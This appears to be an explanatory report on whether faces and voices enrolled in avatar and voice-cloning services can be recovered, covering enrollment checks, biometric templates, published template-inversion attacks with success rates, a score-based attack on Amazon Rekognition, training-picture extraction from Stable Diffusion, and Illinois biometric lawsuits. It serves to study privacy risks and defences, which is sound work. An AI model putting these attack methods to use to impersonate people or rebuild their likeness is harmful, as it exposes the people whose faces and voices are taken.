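# Can enrolled faces and voices be recovered from generative models, and who is liable?

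## Where does a face or voice go after someone enrolls it?

Enrollment means giving a service recordings of one's own face or voice so that it can recognise or reproduce them. Phones that unlock by face use enrollment for recognition. Generative AI services use it to produce, from a short sample, video of a person in places they never went or speech they never spoke. HeyGen and Synthesia sell such video avatars, and ElevenLabs sells voice clones. Google (2026) made its own version free on 17 November. Users of Google Vids, the company's video editor, can now have their likeness narrate videos after supplying a selfie and a voice recording. The feature was previously paid, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost*. OpenAI offered something similar in its Sora app, with consent rules set out in *Launching Sora responsibly*, but Sora has been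 unavailable since 26 April 2026.

Many more people never enrolled anywhere but appear in the recorded speech and video, much of it public, that developers use to train these models. Most of them have no account with the developer and no delete button. For them and for people who enrolled, whether anyone can recover a face or voice, and who is liable if someone does, depends heavily on where it is stored.

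### Models, training and weights

A generative model is a program that produces new images, video, speech or text resembling the examples its developers trained it on. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed set of calculations that use them to turn an input into an output. To set the weights, the developers run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the right one, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this millions of times. Each example adjusts the weights rather than being stored in them as a separate copy, so only experiments can show whether any single example can be recovered.

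Most image and video generators, and many speech generators, are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to training examples and train the model to remove it. To make something new, the software starts from pure noise and cleans it up in steps, with a text prompt or a sample of a person guiding each one. HeyGen's video model takes 24 steps.

### One enrollment from start to finish

Sharma (2026), in *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*, described enrolling by looking into a phone camera, turning the head from side to side and reading out numbers. The avatar was ready a few seconds later. The head-turning and the numbers make it harder to enroll someone else from an old photograph or clip, and the account owner has to be there in person.

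In *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), PatientDesk AI, which makes Turkish speech software for telephone assistants, gives an unusually full account of how it enrolls a voice. The customer uploads one to five minutes of speech, then reads a random Turkish sentence aloud in the browser. The software draws the sentence from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes. A speech recogniser checks that the words are right, and a second program checks that the voice in the live reading matches the one in the upload.

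That second check rests on a template, a short list of numbers computed from a face or voice so that two recordings of the same person give similar lists. (Engineers usually say "embedding".) The design that many voice cloners still follow goes back to a Google team. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, trained a network on 36 million utterances from 18,000 speakers until it could turn a few seconds of speech into 256 numbers that stayed close together for one speaker and far apart for different ones. The usual measure of closeness between two templates *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity,

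similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and usually much lower when they come from different people.

A recognition system treats two samples as coming from one person if this score is above a match threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

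Saygili and colleagues set their threshold at 0.45 after tests on 13 consenting speakers. It let through 11 of 2,460 pairings of different people (0.45%). They report that it rejected 0.5% of genuine readings, but they had only 84 genuine pairs, and a single rejection would be 1.2%, so the figure is presumably an interpolation. Thirteen speakers is also a small sample for estimating either rate.

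A false match rate also means little without the number of comparisons. At 0.45%, a random stranger who tries to pass as one particular customer succeeds about once in 220 attempts. But comparing one voice with 10,000 strangers' stored templates at the same threshold will produce about 45 false matches. For the same reason, if a model's output is said to "match" somebody, a match with one person named in advance is much stronger evidence than the best match in a large group.

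Good clones comfortably exceed thresholds like this one. In tests on four speakers, the company's quick clones scored about 0.65 against real speech from the same person, and its more careful clones scored about 0.77. If the live check uses the same kind of score, as seems likely, a clone could pass it. PatientDesk evidently recognized this problem, because its service refuses to synthesize any sentence currently pending as a challenge. That stops an impostor from using PatientDesk's cloner, but not someone else's. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* notes a related limit in its own check, which can establish that the requester was present and taking part but cannot guarantee that the recording is theirs.

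### Feeding the sample in at generation time

Once the check is done, the service can generate. Some services change the model's weights to do this and others don't, which matters a great deal for deletion. ElevenLabs sells both kinds of product. Its instant clone uses the customer's audio as an extra input each time it generates speech, without changing the weights. Its professional clone changes the weights by training the model further on the customer's recordings, ideally about 30 minutes of them.

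Instant cloning needs very little speech, and a voicemail greeting may be enough. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity to the speaker stopped improving after about four seconds of reference audio. Saygili and colleagues saw gains up to 20 or 30 seconds with a different model and scoring program.

Even if enrollment leaves the model's weights unchanged, the service has to keep the sample, or something computed from it, for as long as the clone works, because it needs it every time it generates. The form depends on the design. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) lists three designs in current use: the model continues the reference recording with the help of its transcript, takes in a single template, or takes in the reference as a sequence of audio tokens, which are codes for short slices of sound.

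*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly released voice cloner that accepts two of these inputs, a template of 192 numbers or a compressed copy of the recording. The compressed copy has 15 frames per second, each with ten codes drawn from lists of 4,096 entries. Each code takes 12 bits, so a second of audio takes 1,800 bits. That is tiny for an audio file, but a decoder can turn it back into the clip, including the words. A service that stored these codes and deleted the original file would still hold the recording. The template keeps far less information. The codes carry rhythm, intonation and the sound of the room along with the speaker's identity, but the template gave better clones, scoring 81.2 out of 100 for similarity against 69.8 for the codes.

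So at least in this model, storing less doesn't reduce quality. The template can still be misused, though, because the model takes that list of numbers directly as input. A thief with the list could make the model speak in the owner's voice. This is one simple way to do template inversion, which means building a face or voice that matches a stored template.

Video services can use a whole recording of the person instead of a short list of numbers. The diffusion model in HeyGen's *Avatar V* (2026) attends to the entire reference video while it generates. The video can last from a few seconds to several minutes, and the model uses it to copy teeth, wrinkles, smile and gestures as well as the shape of the face. The weights do not change for each customer, but HeyGen's software processes the customer's video once into a reusable form that includes much of this detail.

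### Four places where something may remain

An enrolled face or voice is stored most obviously in the original recordings. According to *Create, use & manage your avatar*, Google keeps the selfie and voice recording in the user's account and uses them along with "data derived and generated" from them. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Synthesia collects one recording to create the avatar and another for verification, then compares them to confirm that the same person made both. How long each company keeps this material depends on its privacy notice and the law.

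The system then creates templates, and one enrollment can produce several, such as one for the identity check and perhaps another for generation. A company can handle each one differently. PatientDesk, for example, computes its identity-check template in memory and never stores it.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained so that a general model can reproduce one person. PatientDesk trains one for each professional clone, which takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor and uses between 80 seconds and five minutes of speech. The service uses the result only if it beats the instant clone on recordings held back for the test. PatientDesk stores the adapter, and the server loads it whenever a request names that voice. The company deletes the uploaded recordings seven days after training but keeps the adapter, because that is the product the customer wanted. It probably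 also keeps some reference audio or an encoding of it, because the service falls back on the instant clone of the same voice if an adapter breaks, and the instant clone needs one or the other.

The last place is the weights of the shared model that serves everybody. An enrolled face or voice gets there only if the company also uses enrollment recordings for general training. Google states in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that it does not train its generative models on avatar recordings, except to address abuse or harm. Under its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024), HeyGen may train on customers' recordings with their consent, but not on those of enterprise customers. Whether a company does this matters because one person's contribution to a shared model is not a separate file that the company can delete, as a recording, template or adapter is.

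The face and voice also appear in finished videos, which are outside all four places. Google lets users share an avatar with friends, but warns in *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* that withdrawing it later does not delete what the friends have already made. Anyone who has one of those videos can compute a face or voice template from it.

### People who never enrolled

The shared weights are trained mostly on recordings of people other than the person enrolling. Clark and colleagues trained ZONOS3-Mini on 6.1 million hours of speech from public and private collections. HeyGen drew more than 100 million clips from 50 million raw videos. The real speech used to train Alania-2 is 1,772 hours from public YouTube videos under Creative Commons terms, covering nearly 20,000 clusters of speakers. The other 90% of its training audio is synthetic and was generated by a larger model, which was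 itself trained on speech, so some people's voices influenced Alania-2 only through that model.

People who never enrolled can also have templates, because preparing training data can involve computing one for everyone in it. Clark and colleagues computed speaker templates over short windows of each recording to find stretches where the same person was talking. HeyGen used face similarity to link clips of the same person in different scenes, so that its model could separate the person from the background. Neither procedure requires a name, and whether a nameless template identifies anyone is partly a legal question.

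Nine related lawsuits now before American courts allege that companies derived voiceprints from publicly available recordings and built voice AI with them, without the notice and written release that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires. Illinois voice professionals filed the suits, each a proposed class action, in May 2026. In October, Yelovets noted in *When a voice becomes data* that the allegations remained unproven.

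### What "recovered" can mean

Claims that a face or voice is recoverable from a model can refer to four different results:

- The exact recording: the file itself, or as much of it as compression has left.
- A near-copy: an output that anyone would recognise as one particular photograph or clip, with small differences. If it comes from a training example that the weights retained, researchers speak of memorization, and of extraction when somebody gets it out.
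- A new image or new speech that matches the person, closely enough to pass a match threshold or to fool people who know them.
- Proof of membership: evidence that the person's recordings were in the training data, without any of them coming out. A typical test looks for signs that the model handles those recordings suspiciously better than similar ones it never saw in training.

A model can produce a near-copy from the reference sample a user has just supplied, not only from its weights. *GEPARD*, a speech model from 2026, compresses the reference sample into only eight tokens, a number its developers chose to stop the model from copying the clip verbatim.

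An impostor wants to make the victim appear to say something new, and so needs generated images or speech that match the victim. Exact recordings and near-copies are dangerous mainly as raw material, because a voice cloner needs only a few seconds of audio. Proof that the victim's data was in the training set is no use to an impostor.

A cloned voice that matches a real person's is weak evidence that the model's weights store that voice. Jia and colleagues fed their model random templates and got plausible voices unlike those of its training speakers, so a speech model's range can cover the voices of people it has never encountered. When a clone resembles someone, the likeness may have come entirely from the voice sample given to the model. To show that the weights store someone's voice, an experiment has to withhold the sample and rule out chance matches.

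A high similarity score also doesn't mean that a clone would convince a listener. Clones from ZONOS3-Mini averaged 81.2 for similarity, while genuine second recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. This may be partly because Clark and colleagues had used the same scoring program to reward the model late in training. Human judges are a useful second check. In one 2018 test, listeners gave Jia and colleagues' clones of new speakers 3.28 out of 5 for similarity, compared with 4.67 for real recordings of the same person.

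All four results matter in privacy law. An exact recording or a near-copy is the most direct evidence that a model still contains somebody's data. HeyGen says that biometric data absorbed into weights "in a non-extractable form" is no longer personal data under European law, and a successful extraction would undercut that claim for the model in question. A new matching image or voice bears on a person's rights over their likeness, and the Illinois plaintiffs have added publicity claims based on such rights. Proof of membership is useless to an impostor but could matter a good deal to a plaintiff, because BIPA regulates how companies collect and keep biometric data whether or not it leaks. But it would show only that a company used the recording, and the plaintiff would still have to show that the company made a voiceprint from it.

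## Can a face or voice be rebuilt from a stored template?

A face template is a few hundred numbers that most face recognition systems store instead of the photograph, partly for privacy. Researchers have been turning templates back into faces for nearly a decade. In the best published attacks, the system that made the template now accepts most of the reconstructed faces, provided the attacker knows which system it was. A thief may not need an attack to recreate a voice, because some speech generators take a voice template as input.

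### From a face to numbers and back

A face recogniser is a network that takes a cropped photograph and ends in a fixed list of numbers, usually 512 of them today. To train it, developers gather many photographs of each of a large number of people and set the network the task of naming the person in each one. During training it keeps one direction, also a list of 512 numbers, for every person. If θⱼ is the angle between a photograph's template and the direction for person *j*, the network's probability that the photograph shows person *j* is

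P(*j*) = exp(*s* cos θⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s* cos θₖ),

where *s* is a fixed scale and the sum runs over everybody in the training set. The developers adjust the weights to raise the probability of the right person. This pulls all the photographs of one person towards one direction and pushes different people apart. Afterwards they discard the list of people and keep the part that produces templates, which also works on strangers. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, surveyed recognisers released since 2015 and found that most of them train on some variant of this rule. ArcFace, perhaps the most widely used, adds a margin, so that the right person has to win by a set angle.

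Face-recognition networks are trained to ignore whatever differs between two photographs of the same person, such as lighting, expression and background. A template therefore retains little about the particular photograph but much about the person's face, which makes it useful to an impostor.

An image can't be recovered exactly from its template, because many images give nearly the same template. But an attacker needs only one of them. In the usual set-up, the attacker has black-box access, meaning they can submit images to the recogniser and read the resulting templates but can't see its weights. They submit public photographs and train a second network to reconstruct each photograph from its template. The training score usually combines how closely the reconstruction's pixels and template match those of the original photograph. Like the recogniser, the second network then works on people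 who were not in its training data.

A template of 512 numbers, at four bytes each, takes 2,048 bytes. A colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels, a common size for training recognisers, takes 37,632 bytes uncompressed, about 18 times as much, so the template can't contain even a small photograph. Several attacks produce images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which take more than three million bytes uncompressed. Nearly all of the detail in these images, such as skin texture, hair and a plausible background, comes from the weights of the image generator, which hold what faces generally look like. The template supplies only the features that distinguish the enrolled person's face from other faces.

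*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier black-box attack by Jung and colleagues that succeeded 73% of the time at a threshold of one false match in 10,000, which means only one stranger's photograph in 10,000 would pass. The test faces came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people that most of this research uses. At a 73% success rate, a thief with 1,000 leaked templates could get into about 730 accounts. A thief who instead tried one random stranger's photograph on each account would get into 0.1 accounts on average.

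### Attacks on face templates since 2017

Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, made the first systematic study of the security of templates from deep networks. Their attacker had a leaked template and black-box access, knew nothing about the victim and could try to log in only a few times. The template came from an open-source version of FaceNet, a recogniser designed at Google, and had 128 numbers. Their reconstruction network expanded it in six stages, from a 5-by-5 grid to a 160-by-160-pixel image. Existing photograph collections had too few images or too few people to train this network, so they first trained another network to generate faces and used those.

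On LFW, with the recogniser set to allow one false match in 1,000, it accepted 95.20% of the reconstructions when comparing them with the photograph behind the template, and 58.05% when comparing them with a different photograph of the same person. On a second collection of frontal photographs, the two figures were 73.76% and 38.39%. The same-photo rate applies to an attack on the system that leaked the template, since that system compares the intruder with the same stored numbers. The other-photo rate better indicates whether the reconstruction reproduced the person's general likeness rather than just one picture of them.

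Later attackers used existing face generators instead of building their own image networks. In 2023, Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland published one such attack, which converts a template into the internal code of StyleGAN3, a generator of photorealistic faces.

*Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion so that its only input is a 512-number ArcFace template. This generator changed the results most, though it was not built as an attack. Early tests showed that such a model needs training photographs of a great many different people. A version trained on 70,000 photographs, one per person, preserved identity poorly, while one trained on 4 million photographs of about 200,000 people did much better. The final model was trained on about 21 million images of a million people.

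Arc2Face cannot use other recognisers' templates directly, because two networks trained separately put the same face at different coordinates. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) solves this with a single layer of multipliers, trained in seconds, that converts one system's coordinates into the other's. The paper also re-runs older attacks under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions accepted by a recogniser set to allow one false match in 1,000, with black-box access and ArcFace templates. AgeDB is a set of photographs of famous people at different ages. The last column is for images submitted to a system that uses a different recogniser, HRNet.

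| Attack | LFW | AgeDB | LFW, submitted to HRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, best version | 61.66 | 13.18 | 7.77 |
| Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), with StyleGAN3 | 77.13 | 48.57 | 28.45 |
| Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), without a ready-made generator | 90.67 | 58.07 | 56.62 |
| Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, with Arc2Face | 95.71 | 86.42 | 76.24 |

ArcFace accepts 96.40% of genuine second photographs on LFW at this threshold, so it accepted the Arc2Face reconstructions almost as often as it would accept the real person. RepVGG, a weaker recogniser, accepted 67.11% of the reconstructions but only 58.07% of genuine second photographs. This is probably because the system compared each reconstruction with the template it was built from, while a genuine second photograph differs from the enrolled one in pose, age and light.

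The table also shows a trade-off between realism and match rate, since the 2023 attack that produced blurry, low-resolution faces beat the photorealistic one. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-tested four attacks on ArcFace templates, again at one false match in 1,000. All four passed at least 98.8% of the time against the same photograph. Against other photographs of the person, a method without a ready-made generator reached 98.4%, while the three that used StyleGAN3 reached between 63% and 70%. One of those three, from *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025), predicts a description of each facial feature from the template to make the eyes, nose and mouth sharper. Arc2Face narrows this gap, but Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report that some of its reconstructions are the wrong age or do not preserve the person's ethnicity.

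The quality of the enrolled photograph matters too. Han, Li and Denzler tested their reconstructions on four recognisers other than the one that made the template, at a loose threshold of one false match in 100 (*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, 2026). On average, 83.7% of reconstructions from high-resolution celebrity portraits passed, compared with 63.3% of those from 500 small LFW pictures. The selfies people take to enroll in an avatar service are probably closer in quality to the portraits.

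### When the attacker lacks the recogniser, or the template

All of these attacks work only if the thief knows which recogniser made the template and can query it. Shen and colleagues ran the four re-tested attacks, all trained on ArcFace, on templates from other recognisers. With the match threshold set to allow one false match in 1,000, the success rate fell to about 0.1%, which is what photographs of strangers would achieve.

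Their own attack, published in October 2026, removes part of that protection. They sorted recognisers into five families by how their templates spread out in space, trained one translator for each family, and added a classifier to weight the translators. On six recognisers not used in training, between 25% and 37% of reconstructions passed against the photograph the template came from, and 15% to 17% passed against another photograph of the same person. Keeping the recogniser secret still helps, but a thief with a large stolen database could still produce many reconstructions that pass.

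Kim and colleagues rebuilt faces without a leaked template, using the similarity scores that commercial recognition services typically return for each comparison. Each score shows roughly how close the target's template is to that of a known face, and a hundred scores are enough to estimate the target's template, which can then be inverted into an image. With 100 queries per victim, 92.8% of the resulting images passed as the victim on Amazon's Rekognition at a confidence setting of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement (the default is 80). On three open-source recognisers set to allow one false match in a million comparisons, between 33% and 89% passed.

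The images that fooled Rekognition did not look like the victims. Kim and colleagues had trained their inverter to match templates and to be accurate, at only 128 by 128 pixels. When they substituted Arc2Face, which makes more natural faces, the success rate at a threshold of 99 dropped to 53.9%. An image can therefore match somebody's template without showing what they look like. This is a good reason to check reconstructions with a recogniser not used in the attack, as *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) does. The result still depends on the threshold. *From Measurement to Mitigation* accepts a match at a cosine similarity of about 0.11 on its ArcFace checker, where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On another ArcFace network, Kim and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.54 gives one false match in a million.

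Their analysis also shows that identity takes up only a small part of a face template. When they kept only the 100 directions, out of 512, in which templates vary most, more than 97% of the reduced templates still scored above the one-in-a-million threshold against the originals.

### Voice templates as generator input

To rebuild a face, an attacker has to train a model that turns the template's numbers into a picture. A voice cloning product may already be able to turn a template into speech, as ZONOS3-Mini does. Jia and colleagues took their template from a network trained to verify speakers, so it is the same kind of list of numbers that a voice login might store. The words of the original recording could not be recovered from a stolen template, because the network learns to ignore them.

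The generator needs a template from the encoder it was trained with. In *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025) had to train a separate speech model for each of the three kinds of template they compared. But two of the three encoders come from a public toolkit, so anyone can build a generator to fit them. A conversion layer like the one for faces might also work for voices.

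How much of a person's voice can be rebuilt from such a list depends on the generator as well as the list. In the listening test by Jia and colleagues, clones of new, mostly British speakers scored 3.28 out of 5 for similarity to the real speaker. Real recordings of the same speaker scored 4.67, and real recordings of a different person of the same gender scored 2.25. On audiobook recordings the three figures were 3.03, 4.33 and 1.83. In both cases the clones scored between two-fifths and half of the way from the different person to the real speaker. They kept the speaker's gender, pitch and broad resonances, and some of the speaking rate, but often lost characteristic rhythm and intonation. They also reproduced accents imperfectly, because the developers had trained the encoder only on North American speech.

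Other early results were no better. *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-to-Speech* (Cooper, Lai and colleagues, 2019) used a scale from 1 (definitely a different speaker) to 4 (definitely the same). Clones made from x-vectors, a common template for speaker recognition, scored 2.37 for one group of four new speakers and 1.86 for another. Real speech from the same people, passed through the same final audio stage, scored 2.82 and 2.79. Kunešová and colleagues used a scale on which 50 out of 100 means an even chance that the two voices belong to the same person. Their 23 listeners gave clones of 24 Czech speakers average scores of 47, 43 and 41 for the three templates.

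That would fool some people some of the time. Newer generators get much better results from a template, and ZONOS3-Mini made its best clones from one. So the weak results from 2018 to 2025 were probably due to the limits of the speech models as much as those of the templates, and a leaked voice template that was of little use to a thief at the time may become more useful later.

### Encryption and revocable templates

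Companies protect passwords by storing a scrambled version, called a hash, and comparing hashes at login. This works because the same password always gives the same hash. Two photographs of one face give slightly different templates, and hashing or encrypting them with a standard cipher gives completely different results. As Mai and colleagues point out, the system therefore has to decrypt a template before comparing it. Encryption protects templates on a stolen disk or backup, but the running system needs access to the key, and an intruder there can copy the decrypted template during a login. Some phones reduce this risk by keeping templates and keys in dedicated hardware.

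Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute a similarity score without decrypting the templates. Han and colleagues note that it requires a lot of computation. It does not by itself prevent the attack on Rekognition, which doesn't use stored templates. A service can defend against that attack by hiding the scores, though its own staff may still see them. Kim and colleagues also tested a recogniser whose template space is deliberately distorted relative to public ones, and their success rate against it fell to 0.13% at a false match rate of one in a million.

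The international standard for protecting biometric data, ISO/IEC 24745, sets three criteria that go beyond secrecy:

- Irreversibility: nobody can get from the protected template back to the face, voice or original template.
- Renewability: the operator can cancel a leaked template and issue a different one from the same face or voice.
- Unlinkability: nobody can tell that protected templates in two databases belong to the same person.

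An ordinary template fails all three. The attacks above reverse it. Enrolling again with the same recogniser gives nearly the same numbers, even at another company, so anyone holding both companies' databases can match the templates.

Transformed templates are the main attempt to meet the criteria. The system mixes each template with a user-specific secret and compares only the mixed versions. If a mixed version leaks, the system can replace it by changing the secret. PolyProtect transforms the template with user-specific polynomials, MLP-Hash passes it through a random network and rounds the output to zeros and ones, and SlerpFace rotates it towards random noise.

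Han and colleagues trained their attack on the output of all three methods, using templates from the HFCF recogniser, and again tested it at a false match rate of 1 in 100. Against MLP-Hash, between 55% and 82% of reconstructions passed, depending on which of four recognisers checked them. But they gave every user the same secret, whereas MLP-Hash is designed to give each user a different one, so the experiment is closer to a test of what happens when the secret leaks along with the template.

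PolyProtect and SlerpFace held up better than they appear to from the headline figures. On MobileFace, a small recogniser, 50.3% of reconstructions passed for PolyProtect and 79.4% for SlerpFace. On the other three recognisers, only 5.6% to 15.4% passed. Han and colleagues also gave their image generator unprotected HFCF templates without translating them first, which should produce more or less unrelated faces. On the same three recognisers, 4.2% to 11.4% of those faces still passed. Most of the apparent success against the two methods on these three may therefore be noise, and the MobileFace results are the main concern.

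Two other defences were less effective. Some recognisers disguise the photograph before processing it but leave the template unchanged. Across four of these, the average share of reconstructions that passed ranged from 67.6% to 84.4%, about the same as for ordinary recognisers. Some operators split each template between servers so that no single breach exposes all of it. Reconstructions made from less than 30% of a template's numbers still passed the ArcFace checker 32.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those made from complete templates.

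A service that doesn't need to recognise anybody can remove identity information from its templates. *From Measurement to Mitigation* computes the average template for each of many people, finds the directions in which those averages differ, and removes those directions from the templates, which can still be used for image search. This doesn't work for logins or voice cloning, which need the identity information.

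Templates are harder to protect when they are used for generation than when they are used for login. A login can compare two transformed templates, but a voice generator that works from a template needs the plain one, or something that converts back to it. Revocation is also less useful. A new secret stops the old template from opening an account, but it cannot recall a face or cloned voice that a thief has already made. Apart from any legal duty to delete, it is safest not to store templates that the service can do without. PatientDesk already avoids storing them for its identity check.

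## Can a face be extracted from an image model trained on billions of pictures?

Yes, the faces of a small number of people can be extracted. In 2023 researchers extracted 109 near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, and more than half showed a recognisable person. Most of the originals appeared in the training data at least a hundred times.

Unlike a database of templates, a shared model's weights have no individual entries to steal. Someone who wants to extract a face has to get the model to generate it, so extraction depends on when the model reproduces a training picture instead of making a new one.

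### What a perfect denoiser would do

To train a diffusion model, the developers' software takes a picture *x*, which is a long list of pixel values, picks a noise level *t* at random and draws a list ε of random numbers of the same length. It mixes the two:

*x′* = √*a*ₜ · *x* + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · ε,

where *a*ₜ runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (nothing left of the picture). The network *f* receives the mixture and the noise level and has to predict the noise. Its error is

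‖ε − *f*(*x′*, *t*)‖²,

the squared difference summed over all the pixel values. Subtracting the predicted noise from the mixture gives the network's guess at the clean picture. In a text-to-image model the network also receives the caption.

Now suppose a network made this error as small as possible on a fixed set of training pictures. Its guess at the clean picture would be an average of all of them,

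best guess = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(−‖*x′* − √*a*ₜ *x*ᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *a*ₜ)),

so pictures close to the mixture get a larger share *w*. With very heavy noise the shares are nearly equal and the guess is a blur of everything. But one picture takes over early. Take two grey portraits of 32 by 32 pixels that differ by about 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and cover one of them with noise five times that strong. To the eye it is static. The portrait underneath still typically gets a share several hundred million times larger than the other one's, because faint hints from 1,024 pixels add up.

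A network that fitted its data perfectly would output a training picture chosen at random, because by the last steps a single picture makes up the whole average of training pictures that it computes. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) notes an exception for training sets that grow exponentially with the number of pixels, which no real one does.

Real networks don't fit their training pictures perfectly. They learn a smoother function that also gives sensible results between those pictures, which is how they generate new faces. A network starts to copy where training has taken it past that stage, and this can happen around one picture while the model still generalizes elsewhere.

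### The 2023 extraction

The founding experiment is by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a paper that others usually cite under the name of a co-author, Nicholas Carlini. They call a training picture *x* extractable if an efficient procedure that does not receive *x* as input can produce a picture *x̂* such that

ℓ(*x*, *x̂*) ≤ δ, where ℓ(*a*, *b*) = √(Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / *d*)

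and *d* is the number of pixel values. The distance ℓ is 0 for identical pictures and at most 1. They set the threshold δ at 0.15 for Stable Diffusion. For comparison, re-saving a picture as a JPEG of middling quality moves it by about 0.02. The condition about not receiving *x* rules out a model that merely echoes a sample the user has just supplied.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" describes an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that uses only prompts and the images they produce, but assumes the attacker knows the captions of some training pictures. The researchers looked for pictures repeated in the training data, because the model is far more likely to reproduce those. To find resized and recompressed copies as well as identical files, they used CLIP, a network that turns pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers, and counted pictures whose lists were very similar.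 They then generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated pictures, 175 million in all.

Each generation starts from random noise, so two images made from one caption normally differ. To find copies, the attack flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were all nearly identical to one another. Plain pixel distance gave false alarms on images that shared a grey background, so the attack divided each image into 16 tiles and compared images by their worst-matching tile.

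Of the generated pictures, 94 came within the 0.15 distance threshold of an image in the training set. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked images by eye, which brought the total to 109 near-copies. People were the main subject of 58% of the extracted pictures, or roughly 60 photographs. The rest were mostly products, logos and posters. In the best-known case, the prompt was just the name of the author Ann Graham Lotz, and the model returned her Wikipedia portrait at a distance of 0.031.

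The total is a lower bound for this model, because the search covered a small fraction of the captions and counted a picture only if at least ten copies appeared in 500 attempts. A picture that comes out in 1% of attempts would produce about five copies and be missed. However, these were the most promising captions in the training set, and only about one in 3,200 yielded a picture.

A generated image can also resemble a training picture that the model has not memorized, because a detailed caption steers the model towards something like the picture it describes. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) scored how closely generated images resembled the picture that went with each caption. Judging those scores against random images wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 pictures that the model had not memorized. They then tried a stricter test, which compared each suspect with similar pictures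 generated in the same way, on 61 pictures from a benchmark of verified Stable Diffusion memorization. With an expected false positive rate of 5%, it identified 36 of the 61 as memorized, and a version that picks up occasional copying identified 46. Most of the known cases therefore survive a stricter test. The 2023 cases rest on pixel distance, and two different photographs that fit the same caption would rarely be close enough to meet that criterion.

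Nasr and colleagues also attacked Imagen, a Google model with two billion weights that was not public, and extracted 23 pictures using its 1,000 most repeated captions. That is a rate of 2.3%, against 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, but the difference is overstated because the 350,000 captions used on Stable Diffusion included many that were repeated far less often.

### Twenty-two bytes per picture

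Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights, which take up 3.56 gigabytes at four bytes each. Nasr and colleagues give the size of the training set as 160 million pictures, which works out to 22 bytes of weights per picture. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, describe the training data of the version 1 models as LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.3 billion captioned web pictures, which works out to about 1.5 bytes per picture.

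An uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 bytes, and each face template described in the last section takes 2,048 bytes. The weights are therefore too small to store a template of every face in the training set, let alone the photographs, and they also have to encode what dogs, chairs and oil paintings look like.

But the model need not divide its capacity equally among its training pictures. If each of the 109 extracted pictures took as much space as a 50-kilobyte JPEG, together they would occupy 5.5 megabytes, or 0.15% of the weights. The real figure is probably lower, since the weights already encode what faces generally look like, and storing a photograph takes only the details particular to it. The arithmetic rules out storage of the whole training set but doesn't identify the few pictures that were stored.

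Small training sets remove the limit altogether. Majhi and Bagchi trained models of 3.9 million weights on pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 colour thumbnails, and counted copies among 500 generated images:

| Training pictures | Training steps | Copies in 500 images | Different pictures copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 | 74 |
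| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

When trained on 1,000 pictures, the model had 15,600 bytes for each thumbnail, five times the thumbnail's uncompressed size. It still made almost no copies until it had trained for three times as long. Copying on this scale therefore requires spare capacity, but spare capacity alone does not cause it.

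The tests that found no copies may have missed some. Majhi and Bagchi compared the last model's output with only 2,000 of its 50,000 training pictures, and 500 images is a small sample. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images from 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and found copies of 1,280 different pictures. That is at least one copy in about 820 images, so a sample of 500 could easily contain none.

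### How long the model trains

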